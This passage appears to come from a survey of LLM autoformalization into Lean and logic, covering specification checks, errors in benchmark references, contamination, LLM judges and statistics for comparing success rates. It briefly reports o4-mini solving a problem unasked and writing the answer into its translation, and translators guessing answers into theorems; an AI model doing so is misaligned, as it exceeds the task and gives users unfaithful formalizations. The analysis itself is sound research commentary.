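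Its main drawback is that it often accepts no specification. It returned one for 29.8% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, while voting returned one for 73.3% and 48.8%. But the first drafts contained a correct specification for only 39.2% and 13.0% of the tasks, so many of the specifications that voting returned must have been wrong. The method also used 1.4 times as many tokens as voting.

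The two new languages reduce shared mistakes, but many remain. Dai and colleagues took pairs of wrong specifications and measured how often both had the same wrong meaning. On HumanEval+, this happened for 25.2% of pairs written in the ordinary language and 21.9% of pairs written in the two new ones. On LiveCodeBench, the share fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Both new languages come from the same first drafts, so if all the drafts misread the task, the vocabulary of both languages will probably reflect the misreading.

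When the two languages disagree, the cause may be a gap in the text. Another task gives two words and asks whether the second, or any rotation of it, occurs inside the first, but it doesn't mention empty words. For an empty word, all ten specifications in one language gave yes, while eight of the ten in the other gave no. Of the ordinary drafts, 13 gave yes and two gave no, so a vote would have hidden the ambiguity. The task's author could settle it in one sentence.

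The method depends on a solver that can usually decide whether two formulas are equivalent. Even with such a solver, unresolved comparisons caused 17.6% of the method's failures. The method would be harder to use for Lean statements about topology or analysis, where BEq left 70 of 183 comparisons undecided.

### Trying to prove and refute the statement

A prover can expose some faults without looking at the text at all. To find a vacuous statement, it tries to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. For the version of the school problem with the swapped numbers, one line is enough:

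```
example (n : ℕ) (h : n % 7 = 8) : False := by omega
```

`omega` is a Lean tactic for whole-number arithmetic. Lean accepts the proof, so no n satisfies the assumption and the theorem is true whatever its conclusion. Contradictory assumptions are a fault unless the problem asks for a proof of impossibility, as in the Olympiad problem that Codex translated correctly.

The prover can also try to refute the statement. Drafts that claim too much, such as one that has lost a condition, tend to be false, so this often works for them. The prover can refute both the matrix draft and the draft without a ≤ b. For statements about numbers, a program can test many small values.

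Drafts that claim too little, such as the one about an odd number of girls, are true, so refutation cannot catch them. But a proof can provide a clue if it is much shorter than the problem should require or never uses an important assumption. When Poiroux and colleagues corrected the reference formalizations in ProofNet, they ran a prover on each statement and read the proofs it found to see whether any relied on a flaw in the statement. They also read all the statements themselves and searched for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions, and they went through the whole process three times.

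These checks take little compute when they succeed quickly, and they catch faults that are common in weaker translators. Zhang and colleagues found that many rejected drafts from specialised translators and provers were trivially true, replaced the real claim with `True`, or made impossible assumptions. If the prover finds neither a proof nor a refutation, the user learns almost nothing, because the statement may just be hard. When the answer is known, as in Kabra and colleagues' physics problems, symbolic execution can test much more of the meaning.

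A refutation does not always mean that the translation is wrong, either. Of the 227 textbook statements in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, 18 are false as written or lost some of their context when the researchers extracted them. A faithful translation of a false statement is also false, and a translator that silently adds the missing condition produces a true theorem that the text does not state.

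## The benchmarks and the errors in them

A formalization benchmark consists of texts to translate and a rule for scoring the translations. Most benchmarks also supply a reference formalization for each text, or at least the right answer to the problem. Without either, people or language models have to compare each translation with its original text.

A theorem-proving benchmark gives the model a statement that is already formal, and Lean's kernel checks the proof. Researchers often use the same collection to test autoformalization, but errors in the formal statements affect the two tasks differently. A formal statement that is easier than the English problem can still be used to test provers. But if that statement is the reference for autoformalization, faithful translations are marked wrong because they don't match it.

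These are the main collections:

| Benchmark | Texts | Source | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 488 | School and undergraduate courses, competitions up to Olympiad level | Formal statement |
| ProofNet and ProofNet# | 371 | Undergraduate textbook exercises | Lean statement (corrected in ProofNet#) |
| RLM25 | 619 | Six Lean projects on research mathematics | Lean statement, with the preceding file |
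| Textbook statements | 227 | Four university textbooks | None |
| FormalTCS | 143 | Computer science papers from 2025 and 2026 | Lean statement with a full proof |
| FOLIO | about 3,800 | Sentences from short stories | First-order formula |
| MALLS | about 28,000 | Sentences by GPT-4 | First-order formula by GPT-4 |
| NL4Opt | 289 in the test set | Word problems in linear programming | Optimal value |
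| IndustryOR | 100 | Planning problems from industry | Optimal value |

Zhang and colleagues compared translators and tools on the 227 textbook statements, of which 97 are from algebra, 63 from topology, 48 from real analysis and 19 from complex analysis. The books contain no formal code, and the researchers wrote no reference translations because a statement can have several faithful Lean versions.

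### How a wrong reference fails a correct translation

One miniF2F problem says that r is a real number with r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3 and asks for a proof that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. In school mathematics, a negative number has a negative cube root, so r must be positive. The reference, with a shorter name, is:

```
theorem cube_root (r : ℝ)
    (h : r ^ (1/3 : ℝ) + 1 / r ^ (1/3 : ℝ) = 3) :
    r ^ 3 + 1 / r ^ 3 = 5778 := by sorry
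```

The formal theorem is false, although it looks like a literal translation, because Mathlib defines fractional powers of negative numbers differently from the usual real roots. In Mathlib, (−8)^(1/3) is 1, not −2. The number r = −(3 + √5)³, about −143.6, therefore meets the assumption, since Mathlib evaluates r^(1/3) as (3 + √5)/2, about 2.618, and the sum of this value and its reciprocal is exactly 3. But r³ is negative, so the conclusion fails. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, confirmed this with a counterexample that Lean accepts.

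A correct draft could add the assumption `0 ≤ r`. BEq+ would derive this draft from the reference at once, since the reference is the stronger statement. To derive the reference from the draft, it would have to prove `0 ≤ r` from `h`, which is impossible because of the negative solution. BEq+ therefore fails the correct draft, even with a stronger prover, and passes a draft that repeats the reference's mistake.

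References can also cause failures without being false. Another miniF2F problem asks for the positive solution of an equation with three fractions, and the reference adds the assumption that none of the denominators is zero. A draft without this assumption is also faithful, but to match it with the reference, BEq+ would have to prove that the equation itself rules out zero denominators, and its short list of tactics may not be enough for that.

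Errors in a benchmark's reference formalizations limit the score that even a perfect translator can reach. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries (31.8%) in the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet. If each of those references differs in meaning from its text, a perfect translator can match at most the other 253, or 68%. BEq+ also fails to recognize about half of correct translations when the references are right, which would lower the perfect translator's score to about 33%.

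### Errors in the mathematics benchmarks

The faulty Lean 4 versions of ProofNet are almost direct conversions from Lean 3, an earlier version of the language, so many of the mistakes probably date from the original benchmark. The corrected set, ProofNet#, changes only the reference formalizations. Human judgments and compile rates from the two sets are comparable, but scores from equivalence tests are not, because those tests compare outputs with the references.

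miniF2F has more errors. Ospanov and colleagues compared all 488 English problems with their Lean versions and corrected more than 300 Lean statements. About 40% of the formal statements contained an error, and 16 were impossible to prove, in one case because of a missing pair of parentheses. Their audit covers only Lean, but miniF2F also exists in other languages, and the three faulty examples in Wu and colleagues' Isabelle prompts came from it.

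Many of the Lean versions were easier than the original problems. For example, one problem asks for the distance between the two points where the parabola y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. The Lean version already names the coordinates of the two points and assumes they are different, so the prover doesn't have to work with the curves. Ospanov and colleagues classed 169 problems as simplified, including 81 as excessively simplified.

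Some formal statements also contain answers that the English questions leave out. Wu and colleagues avoided this mismatch by adding the answers to the English texts. Given one such problem without its answer, OpenAI's o4-mini solved it without being asked and put the answer into its translation.

Ospanov and colleagues therefore published two corrected versions. In miniF2F-v2s, the English text includes the answer whenever the formal statement does. In miniF2F-v2c, the text is the original competition problem, and the formal statement leaves the answer open or lists the multiple-choice options. The corrected set still contains errors. One problem in the paper offers the options 0, 1, 2 and log₂ 5, among others, but the v2c formal statement lists 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. That statement is still true, since the right answer is 2, but it does not match the text.

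Zhang and colleagues' textbook statements cannot have wrong references, but 18 of them (7.9%) are false as written or lack context. Zhang and colleagues kept the books' wording, but they marked these 18 in the published collection and repeated their main measurements without them.

RLM25 takes its references from working Lean projects. Each project has a blueprint, a document whose labels connect the English theorems to Lean statements, and Poiroux and colleagues used these labels to pair the two. This saved them from writing references, but it relies on the project's members having stated the same thing in both languages. If the members stated a theorem more generally in Lean, as mathematicians often do when building a library, a literal translation of the English will not match the reference.

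*FORMALTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains one theorem from each of 143 papers at four leading conferences in theoretical computer science. Five experts first rewrote each theorem to include the paper's own definitions. GPT-5.6 Sol then built a Lean proof step by step, with an expert checking every step, and a second expert reviewed the whole. The final statement proved is the reference. Requiring a proof would have caught the cube-root error, because a false statement can't be proved, but it doesn't rule out a vacuous statement.

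The experts had to substantively change 31% of the formal theorems that the model drafted and 15% of the formal proofs. GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the models the benchmark tests. If the references retain its style, BEq+ might match its formalizations to them more easily, although Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher.

Even with correct references, the scoring in FormalTCS is harsh and may fail many faithful drafts. The model receives the English theorem and must write its own Lean definitions for everything that Mathlib lacks. BEq+ then has to prove that the theorem built on these definitions is equivalent to one built on the experts' definitions.

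### Logic

FOLIO consists of short stories written by people, each with a conclusion labeled true, false or unknown. Experts translated every sentence into first-order logic. A program can therefore score a translation by comparing its formulas with the experts' formulas, or by running a solver on it and comparing the verdict with the label. MALLS contains only sentences and formulas, all generated by GPT-4.

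In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), Brunello, Curaba and colleagues checked 275 FOLIO entries and 100 MALLS entries by hand. Two reviewers each examined half of each set and then checked the other's half. They found wrong formulas in 117 of the FOLIO entries (42.5%) and 42 of the MALLS entries. Most of these formulas were grammatical but had the wrong meaning. As a control, the reviewers examined 213 formulas that students had written for a logic course and an automatic grading program had accepted, and found none that were wrong.

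FOLIO's creators had tried to prevent such errors by running a prover on the formulas and discarding entries with the wrong verdict. But a wrong formula can still give the right verdict, and the filter seems to have missed other entries too. When Brunello and colleagues ran Z3 on the original formulas, its verdict differed from the label in 18% of cases. They also corrected 17 wrong labels.

Ambiguous sentences cause failures even when the reference is right. "Every student passed an exam" can mean that each student passed some exam or that all of them passed the same one. A benchmark with a single reference counts one of these readings as wrong. The reviewers found ambiguous sentences in 49 of the FOLIO entries and 51 of the MALLS entries.

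To measure the effect of the errors, Brunello and colleagues had three models translate the original and corrected versions of the benchmarks. On FOLIO, Gemma 4's score rose from 50.9% to 74.2%, GPT-4o-mini's from 48.4% to 61.5% and Qwen3's from 47.5% to 58.5%. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 3.4 points to 15.7, so the errors had hidden most of the difference between the models. Part of the gain may come from the corrected vocabulary that the models also received in the prompt.

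Brunello and colleagues also propose a way to clean such benchmarks with less human review. A language model checks every formula and rewrites those it classifies as wrong, and people then review the flagged cases. With this method, 90% of the FOLIO formulas were correct after people had reviewed about 20% of the entries. Without the model, they would have to review about 76% to reach the same accuracy, because 57.5% of the formulas were correct at the start and reviewing those does not raise accuracy.

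### Planning and optimization

Planetarium is a planning benchmark that pairs English descriptions with PDDL problems. In a sample of 300 descriptions, 58 were contradictory, which limited every method in Vaccarino and colleagues' repair tests to about 81%.

In optimization, the reference is often only the best possible value, such as the 660 euros that the workshop with 40 hours earns from 2 chairs and 12 tables. If the author of the answer key had allowed fractions of a table, the value would be 666.67 euros, for 13⅓ tables. A correct program that requires whole tables would then be marked wrong, unless the scorer tolerates a 1% difference. *OptiMind* (2025) lists confusion between whole and fractional quantities among five common kinds of error, along with missing data, ambiguous descriptions, wrong solutions and problems with no solution.

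Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, had 11 experts look for errors in seven optimization benchmarks, with at least three experts confirming each error. They found errors in at least 26.4% of the NL4Opt test problems and at least 54% of IndustryOR. In MAMO, the figures were 8.13% for the 652 easy problems and 23.7% for the 211 complex ones. For *OptiMind*, optimization experts spent a month on a separate review and found errors in a similar share of IndustryOR, 50%.

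Several groups have since cleaned these sets. NL4Opt originally had 289 test problems. *Solver-Informed RL* (2025) uses a corrected set of 245, *EvoOptiGraph* (2026) uses 214 and *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) uses 213. All three report results on "NL4Opt", but differences between their scores may come partly from the choice of problems. Deleting a faulty problem can also change the difficulty of the set, because long descriptions have more room for errors and are harder to translate. Repairing the problem avoids this, but takes more work and can leave mistakes behind. The *OptiMind* reviewers found five issues remaining in the IndustryOR problems that *Solver-Informed RL* had corrected.

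### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated for a given model if the model's training data included the benchmark's content. Having seen an exercise in English probably helps the model little in translating it, but having seen the reference translation is more serious because the model may reproduce it. Its score is then a poor guide to how it would do on a new text.

miniF2F and ProofNet have been public for years, and researchers also train on them. Weng and colleagues list four methods that used miniF2F for both training and evaluation. This is legitimate if the two uses involve different halves of the benchmark, but the problems then also spread into other training sets. When Poiroux and colleagues tested a translator whose training data came from a model trained on miniF2F and ProofNet, they ran it only on RLM25.

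A corrected benchmark can reveal memorization, because a model that learned the old version should lose its advantage on the new one. Ospanov and colleagues had Lean experts grade single drafts for the test half of miniF2F and of its corrected version, miniF2F-v2s. Kimina-Autoformalizer's score fell from 88.1% to 79.5% and Herald's from 55.3% to 51.6%, while o4-mini's rose from 46.3% to 51.6%. They suggest the specialised translators' training data may have been contaminated. But the corrected problem statements are also more precise and often longer, which may suit a reasoning model better than a small translator.

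To check whether the models could have trained on RLM25's six projects, Poiroux and colleagues compared dates. The projects first became public between 20 October 2023 and 22 March 2024, as the projects' authors confirmed. Llama 3 8B's training data ended in March 2023, Llemma 7B came out in August 2023, and GPT-4o's data ended in October 2023. The oldest project therefore appeared less than three weeks after GPT-4o's data ended, and possibly before, since the data may run to the end of October. The check also covers only the Lean code, and a paper may have been online long before anyone formalized it. The check no longer works for current models, whose training data can include all six projects.

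Wang and colleagues chose recent papers for the same reason, but they also tested the models directly. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 three kinds of prompt for each paper:

- the beginning of a theorem, to be completed
- the beginning of a proof, to be continued
- a short anonymous description of a main result, from which to reconstruct the text

The prompts contained no titles, names or citations, and the models could not search the web. A program then compared each answer with the real text by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, even if other words come between them. If the paper says "the algorithm runs in linear time" and the model writes "the algorithm needs linear time", they share four of the paper's six words in order. Wang and colleagues compared wording rather than meaning because a capable model might work out the right theorem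 without having seen it, but would rarely use the same words.

The overall similarity was below 9.6% for both models. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence of memorization, but the models may still have seen the papers. A model can learn a result from a paper without being able to repeat its sentences, and the test would miss that. The Lean references carry less risk because the experts created them for the benchmark, but models trained later may learn from the published files. The same applies to Zhang and colleagues' textbook statements. The books have no Lean code, but the researchers have released every system's translations with the judges' grades.

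## Reading and comparing success rates

Published rates for translating text into a formal language range from about 2% to almost 90%. The table lists headline figures from 2022 to late 2026. The "Picked with answer" column shows whether the researchers used the known answer, or the final verdict, to choose the best of several drafts, as in pass@k.

| Study | Model | Task | Language | Scoring rule | Drafts | Picked with answer | Problems | Rate |
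|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2022 | Codex | Competition problems | Isabelle | People | 1 | No | 150 | 25.3% |
| Poiroux and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | Undergraduate exercises | Lean | People | 50 | No | 184 | 45.1% |
| Poiroux and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | Undergraduate exercises | Lean | BEq+ | 50 | No | 184 | 23.4% |
| Kabra and colleagues, 2025 | o3 | Motion problems | dGL | Match with known solution | 5 | Yes | 20 | 70% |
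| Patel and colleagues, 2026 | ReForm 8B | Graduate textbook statements | Lean | LLM judge | Apparently 1 | No | About 33,000 | 9.8% |
| Hirtz and colleagues, 2026 | Sage | Competition problems | Lean | LLM judge | 4 | Yes, by the judge | 300 | 73.3% |
| Hirtz and colleagues, 2026 | Sage | International Olympiad problems | Lean | LLM judge | 4 | Yes, by the judge | 175 | 87.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Textbook statements | Lean | LLM judge | 1 | No | 227 | 20.7% |
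| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | Textbook statements | Lean | LLM judge | 1 | No | 227 | 83.3% each |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Research theorems (FormalTCS) | Lean | BEq+ | 8 | Not stated | 143 | 11.2% |

Only two pairs of rows differ in a single respect. The two GPT-4o rows are for the same drafts scored under different rules, and one success rate is almost twice the other. The two rows for textbook statements differ only in the model.

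One model's success rate can vary just as much. Goedel-Formalizer-V2, a specialised translator, passed Hirtz and colleagues' judge on 26.7% of their competition problems with one draft per problem and 42.0% with four. On the Olympiad problems, its rate with four drafts was 19.4%. What appears to be the same model reached 7.1% on the graduate textbooks, and Lu and colleagues got 82% with it on combinatorics problems, using 100 drafts per problem.

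Even the number of drafts is a loose measure of effort, because each of Sage's four drafts may go through five rounds of correction on the competition problems and ten on the Olympiad problems.

Some success rates measure theorem proving rather than autoformalization. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 281 of 341 problems (82.4%). This is close to the model's 83.3% on textbook statements, but people had already written the Lean statements of the 341 problems, and the model only had to prove them. In the same study, on 230 problems with a single proof to fill in, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 when it could use tools to compile and revise its work, and 6 when it had to answer in one reply.

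### Why one rate is 11.2% and another 83.3%

In FormalTCS, the model must write its own Lean definitions for whatever Mathlib lacks, and BEq+ then compares its theorem with the experts' version. The model receives the reference formalization's Mathlib imports and can compile its work any number of times.

| Model | Theorems translated, of 143 | Translation rate | Proof rate, statement supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
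| Claude Opus 5 | 16 | 11.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 10.5% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 9.1% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 12 | 8.4% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 10 | 7.0% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 5.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4 | 2.8% | 14.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 2.1% | 7.7% |

Wang and colleagues had each model write eight drafts per theorem, but they do not say how they got one score from the eight drafts. They label the proof rate as pass@8 and give the translation rate no such label. The translation rate is almost certainly not an average over all 1,144 drafts, which could take almost any value. All eight translation rates correspond to whole numbers of theorems out of 143, which are the counts in the table, and only about one in seven percentages with one decimal place corresponds to such a number. Either a theorem counts if any of its eight drafts matches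 the reference, or some rule picks one draft. If any match counts, a user who asks for a single draft should expect a success rate below 11.2%.

Poiroux and colleagues list 186 exercises in the half of ProofNet they used for final testing, but the same arithmetic shows that their percentages fit 184, the number in the first table.

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the same statements, prompt and Lean version, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. The 19.8% given earlier for GPT-5.2 also required Gemini's approval. The judge accepted 47 translations from GPT-5.2 and 189 from each of the two newer models. Nearly all of that gain came from writing Lean that compiles. GPT-5.2 wrote 54 drafts that compiled, compared with 214 for Astra and 218 for Opus 5.5, and the judge accepted 87% or 88% of each model's compiled drafts. Part of the gain may come from memorization,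 since the four textbooks are public on GitHub and the newer models may have trained on them.

Compile errors probably explain little of Claude Opus 5's 11.2%, because the model could fix them before submitting a draft. The choice of model still matters on FormalTCS, where the best model translated five times as many theorems as the weakest.

The scoring rule, BEq+, recognized 48.3% of the correct drafts in Poiroux and colleagues' collection, and 29.6% of those with long references. If it did as well on FormalTCS and never accepted a wrong draft, Opus 5's true success rate there would be about 23% using the first figure or 38% using the second, compared with the measured 11.2%. BEq+ may recognize even fewer correct drafts on FormalTCS if, for example, a draft defines a graph as a relation between points and the reference defines it as a set of edges. It would have to recognize only 13% of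 correct drafts to account by itself for the gap between 11.2% and 83.3%.

The rule seems to lower scores considerably. When GPT-5.6 Sol drafted formal theorems for the benchmark itself, the experts made substantive changes to 31% of them and found the other 69% acceptable. The same model scored 10.5% when tested on the benchmark. The gap is too large to ignore, even though Sol drafted from the paper and an outline that experts had checked, and reviewers may be lenient towards a finished draft.

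The paper's main conclusion is also weaker because BEq+ rejects many valid translations, while Lean's kernel accepts every valid proof it can check. Wang and colleagues call translation the sharpest bottleneck because Opus 5 translated 11.2% of the theorems but proved 28.7% when given the experts' statements. If BEq+ accepts fewer than 39% of the correct translations, Opus 5 translates more theorems than it proves.

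Research theorems are not always harder to translate than exercises. GPT-4o's single drafts scored higher under BEq+ on the research statements in RLM25 (24.6%) than on the ProofNet exercises (18.5%), as long as the prompt included the preceding Lean file. Missing definitions seem to matter more than the level of the mathematics, and FormalTCS supplies definitions only in English. Patel and colleagues found something similar in graduate textbooks. The best model got only 2.6% right on about 700 entries selected for having the longest chains of earlier definitions. The judge in that study agreed with human labels on just 75% of a sample of statements, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

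The published results are not enough to divide the 72 points between these causes. The textbook statements have no references, so BEq+ cannot score them. An LLM judge could grade the FormalTCS drafts, but the paper reports no such test. It also does not include Astra or Opus 5.5, and Zhang and colleagues did not test Opus 5. The two studies also differ in the number of drafts and in access to the compiler.

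The 127 theorems that Opus 5 failed to match include both real mistranslations and correct drafts that BEq+ could not prove equivalent. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, propose a more informative checker with three verdicts. It reports that two statements are equivalent, or that they are not, only when it has a proof, and otherwise calls the comparison inconclusive. BEq+ also makes the opposite error, accepting a mistranslation when both statements are easy to prove. The new checker guards against this by comparing assumptions with assumptions and conclusions with conclusions. In a test on pairs of unrelated but logically equivalent statements, BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of the pairs and the new checker accepted none. Theorems from research papers are too hard for BEq+'s tactics to prove outright, so this error should be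 rare on FormalTCS.

### When the judge is older than the translator

GPT-5.2 rejected 25 of Astra's compiling drafts and 29 of Opus 5.5's. Zhang and colleagues then had two newer models review all 54 rejections. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean and the textbooks, classified each rejection as a translation error, a mistake by the judge or the result of a faulty textbook statement. GPT-6.1 Sol checked every classification and settled the cases where only one of the two models had found a translation error.

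The review found 4 translation errors, 1 by Astra and 3 by Opus 5.5. It attributed 32 of the other rejections to the judge, 11 to faulty statements and 7 to both.

One faulty problem statement says that two continuous maps from X to Y are equal if they agree on a dense subset and X is Hausdorff, meaning that distinct points have disjoint neighborhoods. The condition should be on Y. Both models translated the statement literally into essentially the same Lean. The judge, GPT-5.2, gave Opus 5.5 a 10 but gave Astra a 4 because the condition belongs on Y. In another case, the judge claimed that a product of two swaps in Astra's draft was the inverse of the intended permutation, but Lean confirms that the product is the intended permutation.

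The clearest real error is in a draft by Opus 5.5 that is meant to count certain groups with n elements, up to isomorphism. Lean compares all the groups using its standard multiplication on the numbers below n, so the count is 1, even for n = 4, where it should be 2.

Opus 5.5 reviewed its own drafts as well as Astra's, which weakens the review, and the method misses some errors. On 69 rejected drafts that people had already labelled, the method found 47 of the 57 real errors (82.5%). At that rate, the 54 rejections here would contain about five errors instead of four. The review also listed ten pairs in which GPT-5.2 accepted one model's draft and rejected the other's essentially identical draft. Lean proves the two statements equivalent in nine of these pairs, so that evidence does not depend on any reviewer.

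Most rejections of older translators' drafts were justified. The same review attributed 44 of GPT-5.2's 46 rejections of Kimina-Autoformalizer's drafts to translation errors. A short calculation shows how the same judge can be right about one system and wrong about another.

Let e be the share of a system's compiling drafts that are wrong. Let m be the share of wrong drafts that the judge misses, and f the share of correct drafts that it rejects. Then e(1 − m) of all compiling drafts are wrong and rejected, and (1 − e)f are correct and rejected. The share of rejections that are real errors is

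e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose a judge with f = m = 10% checks 1,000 compiling drafts. If 300 are wrong, it rejects 270 of them and 70 of the 700 correct ones, so 270 of 340 rejections (79%) are real errors. If only 10 are wrong, it rejects 9 of them and 99 of the 990 correct ones, so 9 of 108 rejections (8%) are real errors. For this judge, fewer than half of the rejections are real errors when fewer than 10% of the drafts are wrong.

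GPT-5.2's judgments did not become more accurate as the drafts improved. By the review's classification, it rejected at least 11.3% of Astra's correctly translated drafts and 12.1% of Opus 5.5's, compared with an estimated 7.9% for the GPT-5.2 system with tools. A judge that rejects 11% or 12% of correct drafts would accept at most 88% or 89% of a perfect translator's drafts, and GPT-5.2 accepted 88% of Astra's and 87% of Opus 5.5's. The two models' identical score of 83.3% may therefore reflect the judge's limit, and it is weak evidence of which one translates better.

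The true success rates of Astra and Opus 5.5 could be higher or lower than the measured ones. If every accepted draft is right and the review is correct about the rejected ones, Astra's rate is about 94% and Opus 5.5's about 95%. If all the rejections were justified and 4% of the accepted drafts are wrong, as in the audit of GPT-5.2's own system, both rates are about 80%. Nobody has checked the drafts the judge accepted from either model.

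Obvious fixes to the judge helped little. When Zhang and colleagues added the relevant Mathlib definitions to its prompt, it accepted 11 of the 32 drafts it had misjudged, up from 10. Asking it five more times left 37 of the 50 mistaken or doubtful rejections in place. Requiring Claude Sonnet 5 to reject a draft as well kept all four rejections that had caught real errors and removed 20 of the others, but only 12% of the remaining rejections had caught real errors.

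### How much a small test can show

On Kabra and colleagues' motion problems, o3 solved 14 of 20 and GPT-4.1 solved 9 of 20. Other problems of the same kind would have given somewhat different counts, and a confidence interval estimates how different.

Suppose a system solves a share p of all problems of this kind. On n random problems, its observed share r will typically miss p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% Wilson interval contains every p for which r lies within 1.96 times that distance. Solving for p gives

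(r + z²/2n ± z·√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For o3, r is 0.7 and n is 20. The numerator is 0.796 ± 0.223 and the denominator is 1.192, so the interval runs from 48% to 85%. For GPT-4.1 it runs from 26% to 66%. A reported success rate of 70% on 20 problems is therefore compatible with a system that fails on half of such problems.

Larger tests narrow the interval slowly, since halving its width takes about four times as many problems. The interval is 7% to 17% for Claude Opus 5 on FormalTCS and 78% to 88% for Astra on the textbook statements. Random variation in which problems were chosen cannot explain a difference that large.

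The interval covers only that kind of chance. It is calculated as if the problems were a random sample and the scoring were correct. Kabra and colleagues, however, deliberately chose tricky problems. GPT-4o scored 45.1% on ProofNet, with an interval of about 38% to 52%, but the same drafts scored 23.4% under BEq+, far outside that interval.

### Comparing systems problem by problem

o3 and GPT-4.1 attempted the same 20 problems, so an unusually easy set would have helped both. Their intervals overlap, but this doesn't show that the models' results cannot be distinguished. Comparing the intervals this way treats the results as if they came from two unrelated sets of problems.

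A better method uses only the problems on which one system succeeds and the other fails. If the systems are equally good, each is equally likely to succeed on such a problem. McNemar's exact test computes the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

The result depends on which problems each model solved, not only on the totals of 14 and 9. Suppose o3 solved everything that GPT-4.1 solved and five more problems. Five fair coins all land on the same side 6% of the time (2 of 32 cases). If o3 instead gained eight problems and lost three, fair coins would give a split at least that uneven 23% of the time, which is weak evidence for the same difference of 25 percentage points. Kabra and colleagues report that the models had difficulty with the same problems, so the first case is probably closer to the truth.

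Zhang and colleagues applied the test to their own rule, which agreed with human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations, and to LeanScorer, which agreed on 45. The two confidence intervals overlap (82% to 96%, and 64% to 85%). But only their rule was right on 11 translations, while only LeanScorer was right on 2. If each method were equally likely to be the one that was right, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the difference is probably real.

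The method also shows which differences could easily be due to chance. With search added to compiler feedback, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 30 statements it had failed without search, but failed on 25 it had gotten right. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time. Adding the compiler feedback itself gained 90 statements and lost 8, a split far too uneven to be plausibly due to chance.

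Results for individual problems also show how much of a benchmark still separates the systems. Of AutoformBench's 341 proof tasks, all nine models solved 129 and no model solved 59, so only the other 153 help show which model is better. Among those, the same tasks were mostly hard for all the models. In the median pair, the lower-scoring model solved just two tasks that the higher-scoring one missed. Astra solved 66 tasks that no other model solved and missed only one that another model solved.

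Arnal and colleagues ran each of two models three times on 72 of the tasks, and each model had the same outcome every time on 69 of them. Single translations seem to vary more, judging by how many statements GPT-5.2 gained and lost when its set of tools changed, so a difference of a few statements between two single runs means little.

### Questions to ask of a published rate

- Did the system write the formal statement, or did it prove one that people had written?
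- What did the problem text contain? In Hirtz and colleagues' competition set, 98.7% of the problems ask for an answer instead of stating a claim. Translators that worked in one step often guessed the answer and wrote it into the theorem, in 70.9% of cases by the study's count. The prompt may also have included definitions or a surrounding file.
- How many drafts, rounds of repair and compiler runs did each problem get, and who picked the draft that counted?
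- What share of the drafts compiled? A low rate can come from bad Lean or from wrong meaning, and the remedies differ.
- How often does the scoring rule reject correct translations and accept wrong ones, on texts as hard as these and from models as strong as these?
- Did people read a sample of the accepted drafts as well as the rejected ones?
- How many problems were there, how did the researchers choose them, and how many are faulty? Without the 18 textbook statements that Zhang and colleagues marked as faulty, the share of Astra's drafts that compiled but failed the judge falls from 11.0% to 7.2%.
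- Could the model have seen the problems, or their formal versions, in training?
- Did the competing systems attempt the same problems under the same conditions, and are the results for each problem public?

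## From single statements to whole papers

Most published success rates come from tests in which a model translates one statement at a time. In 2026, mathematicians also began using agents to translate whole papers, including every definition, lemma and proof. An agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools such as a compiler, a library search and a file editor, choosing each next step based on what the tools return.

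### Definitions that do not exist yet

Most of the work in formalizing a research paper may be in building the definitions and lemmas that its theorems depend on. In *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, Min, He and colleagues (2026) use Euclidean geometry as an example. Before anyone can state the Pythagorean theorem in a formal system for geometry, they have to introduce points and relations such as "on the same side", define angles and triangles in terms of these, and add notation and basic lemmas. The best method they cite translates 71.4% of the theorem statements correctly, but people had already built these foundations. As of April 2026, Min, He and colleagues knew of no method that tried to build them.

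A project may therefore need to build a library first. Before having agents formalize 20 papers on mathematical optimization in *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) formalized part of a textbook so that the papers could share its definitions.

A mistake in a definition carries over to everything built on it. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) translates a logic textbook into 85,000 lines of Lean, where a single lemma can depend on 79 earlier definitions and theorems. One rule in the book allows a step from "P holds for y" to "P holds for everything", provided nothing else is assumed about y. Without this condition, someone who assumes that y is even could conclude that every number is even.

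An agent left out the condition at the very end of the long definition. Lean accepted the incomplete definition, and the early checks missed the fault. Agents then repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem because they could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert traced the dependencies and restored the condition.

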